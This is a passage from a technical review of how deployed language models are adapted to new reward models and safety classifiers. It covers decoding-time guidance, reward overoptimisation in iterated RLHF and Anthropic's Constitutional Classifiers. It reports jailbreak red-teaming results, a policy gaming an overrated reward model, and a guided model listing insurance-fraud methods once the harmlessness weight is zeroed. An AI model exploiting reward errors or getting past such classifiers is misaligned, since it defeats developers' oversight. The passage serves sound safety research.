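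*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) instead trains a separate value function, which predicts the average final reward if the frozen policy completes an unfinished answer. A new reward model requires a new value function, but developers can rescore the sampled answers they used for the old one.

Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Q*, object that this average is taken over the wrong continuations, since guidance will continue after the next token. Suppose one token always leads to a reward of 1, and a second leads to 2 or −1 with equal probability. The averages are 1 and 0.5, so the value function scores the first token higher. But with $\beta = 1$, ideal guidance after the second token would reach the reward of 2 about 95% of the time, making that token worth 1.36 even after the KL penalty.

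Their method, Transfer Q\*, completes the answer after each candidate token using a model already tuned on some reward, then scores the full text. They report up to 1.45 times the average reward of controlled decoding. Generating these completions is slow. When Xu and colleagues timed a version that generated only 20 tokens ahead, a 128-token answer took 131 seconds on one graphics card.

### A reward model that scores tokens

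GenARM, the method of Xu and colleagues, avoids the problem by training a reward model that scores every token. This autoregressive reward model, called the guide below, has the same architecture as a language model and gives each possible next token a probability $\pi_r$. The reward for an answer is the sum of the logarithms:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The guide trains on ordinary preference data with the Bradley-Terry loss, so labellers don't have to rate individual tokens. At run time, the system samples each token from

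$$\tilde\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose the policy gives "ignore" and "respect" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the guide gives them 0.1 and 0.9. With $\beta = 1$, the products are 0.06 and 0.36, so the system picks "respect" 86% of the time. With $\beta = 2$, that falls to 67%. The calculation takes one pass through each model, and both models must use the same list of tokens.

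Xu and colleagues prove that any reward can be put in this form without changing the optimal policy. Subtracting $\log \sum_z e^{r(x,z)}$ from every score turns the reward into the logarithm of a probability, and the optimal policy stays the same because the subtracted amount depends only on the prompt. But the proof applies to the formula for whole answers, which the sampling rule only approximates. For example, suppose the policy and the guide both give "Yes" and "No" a probability of 0.5 as the first token. After "Yes", the policy gives two possible continuations probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the guide gives them 0.1 and 0.9. After "No", both models give 0.9 and 0.1. With $\beta = 1$, the whole-answer formula gives "Yes" a probability of 18%, because the two models favor different continuations after it. The sampling rule gives "Yes" 50%, because it uses only the next-token probabilities.

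The case for the faster rule therefore rests on experiments. Xu and colleagues compared methods on 300 prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, with GPT-4 as judge. The policy and the guide each had 7 billion parameters. GenARM won 48% of comparisons and lost 45% against a version of the policy they had retrained with DPO. Against the same version, ARGS won 24% and Transfer Q\* won 31%. GenARM took 7.3 seconds to generate 128 tokens, slightly less than ARGS.

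A small guide can also steer a much larger policy. The researchers used a 7-billion-parameter guide with supervised Tulu 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and compared the results with DPO versions of those models on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2. The guided model beat the DPO version at 7 billion parameters and nearly matched it at 13 billion. At 70 billion, guidance recovered more than 70% of the improvement from DPO. Guidance also beat best-of-16 at every size. The models date from 2023, and the first comparison capped answers at 128 tokens, so the results are weak evidence about long reasoning or agents.

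Developers can't use an existing reward model with GenARM. An ordinary reward model gives a single score per answer, so they have to train a guide, usually on the preference data used for the reward model.

### Adjusting several preferences at once

Developers may want to change only the balance between rewards, such as by giving harmlessness more weight for one group of users. With GenARM, they can train one guide for each preference and weight it by raising the guide's probabilities to a power. But three preferences require running three guides alongside the policy, and none of the guides has been trained to trade off its preference against the others.

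Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, replace these guides with one that takes the list of weights as an input. They build on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap kind of fine-tuning that freezes a network's weight matrix $\theta_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds. PARM inserts a small matrix $W$ between them:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_0 + s\, B\, W(\alpha)\, A.$$

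Here $\alpha$ is the list of weights and $s$ is a fixed scale. One block of $W$ stays the same for every $\alpha$ and holds what the preferences have in common, while another block depends on $\alpha$. During training, the researchers repeatedly draw a random $\alpha$ and use it to weight the loss for each preference. Afterwards, someone can change the balance between preferences immediately by entering new weights.

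Lin and colleagues measured how well the answers covered the possible trade-offs between preferences (hypervolume) and how closely the rewards matched the requested weights (mean inner product). Both metrics use scores from reward models, and higher values are better.

| Guide and policy | Method | Hypervolume | Match to weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B guiding Alpaca-7B, two preferences | GenARM | 99.3 | 0.80 |
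| | PARM | 113.4 | 2.59 |
| 7B guiding Alpaca-65B, two preferences | GenARM | 114.8 | 1.81 |
| | PARM | 121.7 | 3.46 |
| 1.1B guiding LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, three preferences | GenARM | 44.4 | 0.93 |
| | PARM | 82.1 | 1.42 |

In the three-preference test, PARM took 39 seconds to generate 512 tokens, about 19% less than GenARM's 48 seconds. Lin and colleagues describe PARM as $k$ times faster for $k$ preferences, but that counts only the reward models that guide the policy, and both methods also have to run the policy itself.

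PARM can rebalance only the preferences it was trained on, so adding a new preference requires a new guide. The preference weights also act as a safety control. With the harmlessness weight set to zero, the guided policy listed several methods when asked how to commit insurance fraud.

### Counting the old reward twice

Guidance can count the old reward twice, just as continued training from the old policy can. When the new reward corrects the old one, guidance should use only the difference, the new reward minus the old one. In the invented-citation example, with $\beta = 1$, guidance by the new reward multiplies the old policy's probabilities by $e^0$, $e^1$ and $e^0$, while guidance by the difference multiplies them by $e^0$, $e^0$ and $e^{-2}$.

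| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Guided by the whole new reward | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Guided by the difference | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.13 |

The last row is the correct optimum. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) uses the difference when it adapts a policy already tuned on another reward.

Applying the difference token by token requires two guides, one for each reward. The system multiplies the policy's probability for each token by the new guide's probability and divides by the old one's, with both guide probabilities raised to the power $1/\beta$. A simpler option is to guide the reference policy, which was not trained on the old reward. Xu and colleagues did this in their experiments, where the frozen policies were supervised models. However, this option discards everything else the policy learned in later training.

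In a variant of best-of-N, developers can draw $N$ samples from the old policy, weight each by $e^{(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})/\beta}$, and pick one at random in proportion to its weight. As $N$ grows, the result approaches the new optimum, whereas ordinary best-of-N approaches the answer with the highest new score.

Developers who build on another company's model usually can't subtract the old reward because they have never seen it. PARM's three-preference test used a chat model that Meta had already tuned for helpfulness and safety, so the guide's rewards were added to Meta's. Wang, Lin and colleagues show that such a starting point can be hard to shift. In their example, a policy gives a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values them at 1 and 2 respectively. With $\beta = 1$, guidance raises the neutral answer only to 23%. If the reward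 model exaggerates the user's preference by scoring the answers 0 and 3, the neutral answer reaches 69%.

They also derive the best exaggeration when rewards must stay between 0 and a limit $B$. It gives $B$ to every answer above a threshold and 0 to every answer below it. The threshold is the average value that the guided policy ends up delivering. In practice they use a smoother version. GPT-4 rated its answers at least as good as those of the unmodified methods in about two-thirds of comparisons, counting ties in its favour. This approach treats the symptom without identifying the old reward, and it relies more on the new reward model being right.

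### Rewards built from known features

In one case, a reinforcement learning agent can use a new reward without any new training. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) considers tasks where the reward changes but the environment behaves as before. The method requires the reward to be a weighted sum of known features, $r = \phi \cdot w$. For a delivery robot, $\phi$ might be parcels delivered, energy used and minutes spent among pedestrians, and $w$ holds the value of each.

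For every state and action, the system learns the successor features $\psi$, the total of each feature that it can expect if it takes that action and then follows a given policy, with later amounts discounted. The value of the action is then

$$Q(s,a) = \psi(s,a) \cdot w.$$

Suppose a robot following one route policy delivers 10 parcels, uses 30 units of energy and spends 8 minutes among pedestrians. Following another, it delivers 8 parcels, uses 35 units of energy and spends 1 minute among pedestrians. With weights of 1 per parcel, −0.1 per unit of energy and 0 per minute among pedestrians, the policies' values are 7 and 4.5. If the operator changes the last weight to −0.5, the values become 3 and 4, and the robot can switch to the second policy at once.

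Barreto and colleagues go further with generalised policy improvement. At every step, the agent takes the action with the highest value under any of its stored policies. If the successor features are accurate, the combined policy does at least as well as each stored policy from every state, but it may still fall short of the best possible policy for the new reward. The researchers tested the method on navigation tasks and a simulated robotic arm.

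The linear assumption rules out most replacements of a language model's reward model. Developers can change the weights on existing features, but they can't add a reward for something that no feature records, or one that depends on a combination of features unless the combination is itself a feature. Changing the balance between fixed preferences, as PARM does, fits the assumption. Retraining only the reward model's last layer would also fit, because the score is a weighted sum of the activations below that layer. In principle, a value function could predict those activations for the finished answer, and controlled decoding could then use new last-layer weights immediately. Retraining the whole reward model changes the activations as well, so the value function's predictions would no longer apply.

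### Failures of guidance on newer models

Controlled decoding has failed on at least one widely used model. Wang, Lin and colleagues sampled ten answers from Llama3-8B-Instruct to each of 10,000 prompts, scored them with a public reward model, and trained a value function on the results. Guiding decoding with this function made the policy's average reward fall quickly, even at low strength. With scores from a second reward model, the best improvement was 0.06, which they consider indistinguishable from noise. Neither doubling the number of prompts nor trying other learning rates and network designs helped.

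The same method did improve Qwen3-8B, from 2.76 to 3.09 on HH-RLHF prompts. ARGS, the cruder method, raised Llama3-8B-Instruct from −0.24 to 1.87. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that the value function failed to generalise from its training prompts to the test prompts, while ARGS avoided the problem by using the reward model directly. They did not test this explanation. Their value function took the policy's last hidden layer as input, so developers would also have to recheck it after any update to the policy.

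The gains for ARGS call for some caution because the reward model that steered the answers also graded them. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, researchers increased the guidance strength, $1/\beta$, from 0.5 to 2. The average reward rose, but GPT-4 eventually rated fewer than 40% of the guided answers as good as or better than the unguided ones. Capping the reward for each token at 2 prevented the decline, though it lowered the reward model's scores. A developer who tuned guidance by the new reward model's own score would have chosen the settings that made the answers worse.

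### When guidance costs more than retraining

The methods differ in what developers have to prepare for a new reward and in how much work they add to each answer.

| Method | Needed for a new reward | Extra work at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | The reward model | $N - 1$ more answers and $N$ scores |
| ARGS | The reward model | A reward-model pass for every candidate token |
| Transfer Q\* | The reward model and a tuned policy | A continuation for every candidate token |
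| Controlled decoding | Rescored answers and a new value function | A small network's pass for every candidate token |
| GenARM | A new guide | One guide pass per token |
| PARM | New weights, or a new guide for a new preference | One guide pass per token |

Retraining uses computation once, while guidance adds computation to every answer, so guidance eventually uses more in total on any busy system. As a rough example, suppose the preference data contains 100 million tokens and retraining means one pass of DPO. Training a network on a token takes about three times as much computation as running the network on it, so retraining takes about as much as running the network on 300 million tokens. Best-of-16 writes 15 extra answers for each one it returns, so its extra computation passes that of retraining after about 20 million tokens of returned text, or 40,000 answers of 500 tokens.

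A 7-billion-parameter guide for a 70-billion-parameter policy does much better. Training the guide takes a tenth as much computation as retraining the policy, and running it adds a tenth to the computation for each answer. Guidance then uses less total computation than retraining for about the first 2.7 billion tokens, or 5.4 million answers. If the guide is as large as the policy, it saves nothing even at the start, because training it takes about as much computation as retraining the policy. These figures leave out the delay to users and the resources needed to test a new policy. Reinforcement learning needs more computation than DPO, which would make each break-even point come later.

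Developers can also use guidance first and retrain the policy later. With best-of-N, they can apply a new reward model immediately, save the answers it selects, and later fine-tune the policy on them. Beirami and colleagues note that Meta used best-of-N answers to fine-tune Llama 2. Once the policy has learned from the saved answers, developers can stop the extra sampling, but any mistakes the reward model made in choosing those answers are then in the policy's weights.

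## What happens to the reward model when the policy changes?

Changing the policy doesn't alter the score that a text-reading reward model gives a fixed answer, but the reward model can still become stale, because its accuracy depends on which answers it has to score. Developers fit it to comparisons between answers from an earlier policy, usually the supervised model, and reinforcement learning then makes the policy write different ones. (If a reward model reads the policy's hidden states instead of text, even its scores for a fixed answer can change.)

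Suppose that answers improve with length up to 300 words and get worse after that, and that the reward model can learn only a straight-line effect of length. The supervised model writes answers of 100 to 250 words, so the reward model learns from comparing them that longer is better, which is true in that range. Training then pushes the policy to write 600-word answers, where longer is worse. Collecting another million comparisons from the supervised model would not correct the error, because they would cover the same range of lengths.

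*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes this in general terms. A reward model usually can't match human judgement on every possible answer, so training finds the best compromise for the answers in its data. The best compromise for a later policy's answers is generally different, and training on unlimited labels for the old answers wouldn't produce it. This argument assumes the reward model is too simple to match human judgement exactly. With unlimited data, a model that could match it would learn the right scores from any policy that gave every answer some chance of appearing.

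### The overoptimisation curve

Overoptimisation occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising but the answers stop improving. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made it easier to measure in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023) by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. They trained a smaller proxy reward model on the gold model's preference labels, then trained a policy on the proxy's scores. Since the gold model can score any answer, researchers can plot both scores against the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. As the divergence grows, the proxy score keeps rising, while the gold score rises, levels off and then falls.

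Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) report in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that the same study found that larger reward models and more preference data reduced overoptimisation, while the size of the policy did not change the shape of the curve. Later work on retraining reward models has mostly kept the gold-model design. That design tests whether a small model can keep matching the judgments of a fixed, consistent judge, which is easier than matching those of people who disagree with one another.

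### Four rounds of retraining

The usual remedy is to repeat the cycle of labelling, reward-model training and policy training, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Wolf and colleagues studied what developers should carry over from one round to the next.

Their policy was Pythia-410M, a small open model that they had fine-tuned on demonstrations from AlpacaFarm, a dataset of instructions for testing such methods. The proxy reward models had 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human judge. Each of the four rounds added preferences on 1,000 instructions and then ran 6,000 steps of PPO. Most configurations ran with eight random seeds.

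The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 nats (the unit of KL when the logarithms are natural) reduced the policy's reward by 0.02 points. Because the penalty was so weak, the policy overoptimised badly in the first round, and its gold score fell below zero past about 200 nats.

The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed every round when the researchers trained each reward model on all the preference data collected so far and restarted the policy from the supervised model. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Average scores also understated the problem, because at high KL the distributions of proxy and gold scores drifted apart again in every round.

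| What carries over | Option | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | All rounds | Highest gold scores, with the clearest lead from 50 to 200 nats |
| | A fixed-size sample from all rounds | Slightly better than the latest round alone |
| | Latest round only | Far better than round one at high KL |
| Reward model | Latest only | As good as the combinations at 70M parameters |
| | Average of all rounds' scores | Close to the all-data result at 160M |
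| | Lowest of all rounds' scores | Close to the all-data result at 160M |
| | Average of all rounds' weights | No clear gain at 70M |
| Starting policy | Supervised model | Most robust |
| | Blend of the last policy and its own starting point | Steady improvement, but the worst runs never recovered |
| | Last policy | Average gold score no higher than zero in rounds three and four |

Keeping all the data gives the reward model four times as many labels by the last round, so part of the advantage comes from having more labels. The runs that used only the latest labels separate this effect from that of fresh answers. In round four, these runs had the same number of labels and the same starting policy as in round one, but a later policy had written the answers. They still avoided the collapse at high KL, so fresh answers help even when the number of labels stays the same, though this configuration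 had only four seeds. Developers have already paid for the old labels, so discarding them saves only some training time.

Keeping old reward models is less useful. Averaging their scores requires running all of them during policy training, and at 70 million parameters it was not significantly better than using the newest one alone.

### Policies that don't recover

The choice of starting policy matters most to anyone who wants to fix a reward model and continue training. When Wolf and colleagues started each round from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimised again in round two and did not recover, even though the reward models were learning from new labels throughout. Parallel runs that used the same kind of data but restarted the policy from the supervised model improved every round.

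They attribute the failure to falling entropy, meaning that after long training the policy gave a narrower range of answers. A corrected reward model then has few better answers to reinforce. The KL penalty in these runs was also measured from each round's starting policy. In theory, this builds the old reward's mistakes into the new target, but at a weight of 0.0001 the penalty was probably too weak to matter much.

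The blended start is a compromise. If $\theta_{k-1}$ holds the weights of the last policy and $\theta^{\text{start}}_{k-1}$ the weights from which its training began, the next round starts from

$$\theta^{\text{start}}_k = (1-\eta)\,\theta^{\text{start}}_{k-1} + \eta\,\theta_{k-1},$$

where $\eta$ sets how much of the last round to keep. Average gold scores rose steadily with this method, and more so with the larger reward model, but they never caught up with restarting. Blending also failed to rescue the runs that had overoptimised most.

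Restarting also has drawbacks. Each round repeats the policy training of earlier rounds, and the policy can get only as far from the supervised model as one round allows. For a large model trained in many stages, going back to the supervised model could mean repeating months of work. Wolf and colleagues therefore stress early stopping for anyone who carries a policy over. Their experiment shows that a policy can become unrecoverable, but because their policy was tiny and their penalty very weak, it doesn't show how soon this would happen to a large model under a normal penalty.

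### Reusing old labels

New labels are the expensive part of each round. Ackermann and colleagues try to do without them by reweighting the old comparisons, so that a comparison counts for more if the current policy would be likely to write both answers.

Write $\pi$ for the current policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the supervised model that wrote the labelled answers. Each comparison's training loss is multiplied by the importance weight

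$$w(x, y_c, y_r) = \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)\,\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}.$$

The chance that a labeller prefers $y_c$ to $y_r$ doesn't depend on which policy generated them, so it cancels out of the ratio. On average, the weighted loss on old answers equals the unweighted loss on answers from the current policy.

In the invented-citation example, the reference policy gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and training changed them to 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. A comparison of A with B gets a weight of 0.35, A with C 0.95, and B with C 2.56. Retraining the reward model therefore gives the most weight to comparisons that involve C, the answer the policy now gives most often.

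The full procedure, called off-policy corrected reward modelling, has five steps.

1. Sample pairs of answers from the supervised model and label them once.
2. Train a reward model on the labels, weighted for the current policy. In the first round every weight is 1.
3. Train the policy on that reward model for a fixed number of samples (100,000 in most of the experiments), with the KL penalty measured from the policy at the start of the round.
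4. Reset the value function and the optimiser's stored state, because both relate to the previous reward model.
5. Return to step 2.

The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. After reweighting, the reward model should be accurate near the current policy instead of the supervised one, so the current policy becomes the KL reference.

The researchers used a public reward model with 8 billion parameters as the judge and labelled about 278,000 pairs for each supervised model. They measured how often the judge preferred the policy's answer to the dataset's reference answer.

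| Task and policy | DPO | Ordinary RL | Corrected, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The top row averages three seeds, and the other rows each report a single run. With GPT-4.1 nano as both labeller and judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

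These are large gains for no extra labels, but it is doubtful that the importance weights produced them. Exact weights vary too much to use on long answers, where the ratio multiplies hundreds of token probabilities. If 100 pairs out of 10,000 have a weight of 50 and the rest 0.5, the estimate is only about as precise as one from 390 equally weighted pairs. Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights by raising them to a power, which they set to 0.001. At that setting, a pair that the current policy is a billion times less likely to write than the supervised model would still have a weight of about 0.98, so the retrained reward model must be very close to an ordinary one trained on the same labels. At a power of 0.03, which gives the weights more effect, the win rate was 72.2%, compared with 74.4% at the default of 0.001.

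Their ablations, each a single run on Pythia 1B, point to the KL reference instead.

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the resets | 60.0% |
| PPO with the moving KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the reference while keeping the original reward model gave about two-thirds of the full method's improvement. These comparisons don't include a run that combines the moving reference and the resets with a reward model retrained without weights, so they can't show what the weights add. In the exact formula, training twice on the same reward with a moved reference is the same as training once with half the $\beta$. Weaker penalties with ordinary PPO also helped, but not as much.

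The best evidence for the weights themselves comes from a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a very small reward model, where the researchers used the weights without flattening them. The reward model's accuracy fell as the policy changed and recovered after each reweighting. The policy came close to the optimum in three rounds, while ordinary PPO stalled.

This method carries the policy over from round to round, an approach that failed for Wolf and colleagues. The results don't necessarily conflict, because Ackermann and colleagues had hundreds of times as many labels and a much stronger KL penalty (a weight of 0.05), so their policy was probably in better condition when each new reward model arrived. A moving reference would still be a poor choice after a serious reward-model failure, because it would keep the policy near the answers that the faulty model encouraged.

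### How a policy shapes its own reward model

In repeated training, the policy's answers become the reward model's next training data. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses this loop as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy is the leader and the reward model is the follower.

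Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the policy as if the reward model were fixed. In the game, a change to the policy also changes the retrained reward model, and so the scores. Gauthier and colleagues show that taking this into account amounts to training on a different reward,

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \langle g, I(x,y) \rangle.$$

Here $I(x,y)$ is how the reward model's weights would change if answer $y$ counted slightly more in its training data, and $g$ is the direction of weight change that would most raise the policy's average score. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when $I(x,y)$ and $g$ point in broadly the same direction.

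An idealised case shows why a policy should do better by taking into account its influence on the reward model. Suppose developers retrain the reward model to convergence on true quality ratings of the policy's current answers, using least squares with a free constant term. The reward model's errors on those answers then average to zero, so the policy's average score after retraining equals the average quality of its answers. Maximising that score therefore maximises quality. Ordinary training instead maximises the score before retraining, so it also rewards answers that the reward model currently overrates.

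Computing $I$ exactly is impractical for a large network. For a reward model trained on ratings, Gauthier and colleagues replace the extra term with

$$-\gamma\,\big(r(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\,\lVert \nabla r(x,y) \rVert^2,$$

where $U$ is the answer's true quality, $\gamma$ sets the strength, and the squared gradient measures how easily training can change this answer's score. Suppose $\gamma$ times the squared gradient is 0.5. An answer that scores 5 but is worth only 2 loses 1.5 points and drops to 3.5. An answer that scores 4 and is worth 4 keeps its score and now ranks higher. They call this method foresighted policy optimisation.

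Developers don't know $U$, so the paper also offers a lookahead version that uses how an answer's score changed between the last two versions of the reward model. If the latest update lowered the score, the answer was probably overrated and may still be.

Gauthier and colleagues argue that training without a correction can lead to what they call alignment collapse. The policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates, and by the time retraining has corrected those scores, the policy has moved on to other overrated answers. In a simulation with a ten-dimensional action and a small neural network as the reward model, the policy approached the best action under standard training and then drifted away. With the correction, which used the true quality in this test, the policy reached the best action.

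Their further tests suggest that the loop does not inevitably cause collapse. The reward model had two hidden layers of 32 units and trained on the 50 most recent samples. Either widening the layers to 256 units or keeping every past sample largely eliminated the collapse, but enlarging the memory to 500 samples did not reliably help. A developer with a sufficiently large reward model and all the old data may have little need for the penalty. The benefit of keeping all the data fits Wolf and colleagues' finding that training on the data from every round worked best.

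The evidence from language models is thin. Gauthier and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 500 steps with a single seed, and updated only the last layer of the reward model. At each step, the policy wrote eight short answers to one prompt and was trained on the answer with the highest corrected score. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained policies' answers on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

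| Correction | Wins against standard training | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 |
| Lookahead | 242 | 201 | 374 |

The correction in the top row used the simulated judge's preferences for all eight candidates, which standard training did not have. Anyone with that many labels could choose the best answer directly. The judge was also a frozen copy of the policy's starting model and scored text by how probable it was under that model, so some of the benefit may have come from keeping the policy close to where it started, as a KL penalty would. The lookahead version doesn't need the extra preferences, but its advantage is small, with a one-sided p-value of 0.029.

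### Small updates to both parts

Another way to keep the reward model current is to update it so often that the policy changes little between updates. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model as the policy. A separate reward model, based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, simulated the human choices.

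They compared three schedules. In the offline version, all the labelled answers come from the supervised model, and the researchers train the reward model once and then the policy. In the periodic version, they retrain both parts from their initial weights after every 400 batches of 64 choices, using all the data so far. This is close to the combination that worked best for Wolf and colleagues. In the online version, both parts keep their weights and change a little after every batch:

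1. The current policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts.
2. The simulated labeller compares two of the 16 answers for each prompt.
3. The reward model takes one training step on the 64 choices.
4. The policy takes a step using the updated reward model's scores, and then another on 64 new prompts without labels.

A penalty holds the policy close to a moving average of its own recent weights, so the reference moves continuously.

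Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then collapse, which Asghari and colleagues call tanking. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse but worsened results. To address this, they add a small constant to the training signal. If the reward model gives one answer an 80% chance of beating another, the policy would normally receive +0.3 for that answer and −0.3 for the other. With a constant of 0.01, for illustration, the signals become +0.31 and −0.29, so training pushes the first answer's probability up slightly more than it pushes the second's down. Frequent updates to the reward model were evidently not enough to keep training stable without this change.

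With the same number of labels, the periodic and online schedules both beat the offline one. The largest gain came from also choosing which answers to label. The researchers added 100 small networks to the reward model, each producing its own score, and sent the labeller the pair of answers on which the networks disagreed most. For a question about the sentiment of a sentence, comparing "positive" with "Neutral" would be informative, whereas comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." would waste a label. With fewer than 20,000 labels, this version matched offline training on 200,000. The researchers also project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but that figure comes from extending fitted curves well past the data.

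Ackermann and colleagues, by contrast, got better results when they retrained the reward model less often, after every 100,000 samples rather than every 50,000 or 25,000. They suspect this is because the value function has to learn from scratch after each reset. Asghari and colleagues' method has no value function to reset, so the two results may differ more because of the choice of algorithm than because of any ideal retraining interval.

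Online updating also changes what developers need from labellers. The simulated labeller immediately returned 64 choices at a time, whereas the commercial contracts that Lambert describes deliver data in weekly batches, which would suit the periodic schedule better. The simulator also judged the final policies, so the saving was measured only by the simulator's own judgments.

### When new human labels are needed

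Retraining a reward model on stored comparisons takes little compute. Reweighting the comparisons also takes little, since the old and new policies each need only one pass over the labelled answers. Reweighting requires the probabilities that the original policy gave those answers, so developers should save them, or the policy itself, when they collect the labels. Both methods change only how much weight the reward model's training gives to answers that people have already judged. If the policy has begun to write 600-word answers and the longest labelled one has 250 words, no choice of weights will train the reward model to recognize that the new answers are too long.

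Having the system label its own new answers is unreliable. Ackermann and colleagues tested an existing method that samples answers from the current policy, gives them synthetic preference labels and retrains the reward model on them. The method did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four comparisons. A stronger model can judge the answers, as in most of these experiments, but then the policy learns that model's preferences, including its mistakes.

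To find out whether they need new labels, developers could have people compare 400 pairs of the current policy's answers, then check whether the reward model agrees with those judgments as often as it does on held-out pairs from the original data. With 400 pairs, an agreement rate near 70% has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, so a ten-point fall would be clear. If agreement has held up, the old labels are still good enough for the policy's current answers. If it has fallen, developers can combine the new comparisons with all the old ones to start the next training set. The most useful pairs to add are those on which several versions of the reward model disagree.

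New labels are also necessary when the standard itself has changed, such as when a company now wants shorter answers or stricter medical advice. People then have to judge some of the old answers again, because the stored labels record the old standard.

Updating the reward model may not be enough to fix the current policy, which may have already stopped producing good answers to some prompts. Before training the policy further, developers can sample many of its answers to the prompts where the old reward model was most wrong and check whether any are good. If some are, further training with the updated reward model can make good answers more common. If none are, it is safer to go back to a version of the policy that still produces them.

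## Which safety classifiers can be replaced without touching the model?

Developers can replace a safety classifier without retraining the policy if the classifier reads only text, and the new one takes effect with the next request. It may work less well in use than it did in testing, because its error rates depend on the text it receives, and the policy writes much of that text.

### From written rules to a new classifier

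Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published a procedure for updating classifiers. The procedure, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), starts from plain-language content rules called a constitution. An update has five steps.

1. Edit the content rules. One list covers what to block, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and another covers what to allow, such as explaining high-school chemistry.
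2. Generate examples. A language model writes requests for the categories on both lists, then harmful and harmless answers. Further processing translates and paraphrases them and imitates known attacks.
3. Fine-tune a language model on these examples and on a pool of ordinary harmless text.
4. Choose a threshold that catches as many test attacks as possible within a limit on false positives.
5. Deploy the new classifier around the policy, whose weights stay the same.

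The 2025 system had an input classifier that checked the request and an output classifier that rescored the answer after every token, stopping it if the score passed the threshold.

Adding examples generated from the list of allowed content improved robustness by more than 40%, probably because they taught the classifiers to distinguish allowed from disallowed content. Without them, a threshold low enough to catch most attacks would also block many harmless questions.

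Two choices made the classifiers less dependent on the policy they guarded. The training examples came from a version of Claude without harmlessness training, which would answer requests that the public version refuses. The updated classifiers also started from a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had only been pretrained. Versions with harmlessness training made worse classifiers, and Sharma and colleagues suspect that this training had taught them a broader definition of harm than the one in the content rules. A new release of Claude alone therefore doesn't make the training data obsolete.

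*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) applies the same approach to an open multilingual input classifier. Its developers also fix the content rules before generating any examples.

### Robustness, refusals and cost in 2025

Anthropic tested a prototype and an updated version, which had different content rules and guarded different releases of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a test with cash prizes, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a field. No participant reported a jailbreak that got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical as a product.

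The updated version covered only chemical weapons and used smaller classifiers. It cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the same work, says the increase in refusals was not statistically significant.

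The post also reports a week-long public demonstration on chemical weapons, in which one entrant found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, so the demonstration did not test how quickly the company could update them.

The content rules affect the refusal rate even when the training method stays the same. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%. Developers who edit the rules should therefore measure refusals again before deploying the updated classifier.

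### Reading an answer together with its question

An output classifier that reads only the answer can't determine whether "Double the amount and leave it overnight" is safe advice, because it is good advice for bread dough but could be dangerous for something else.

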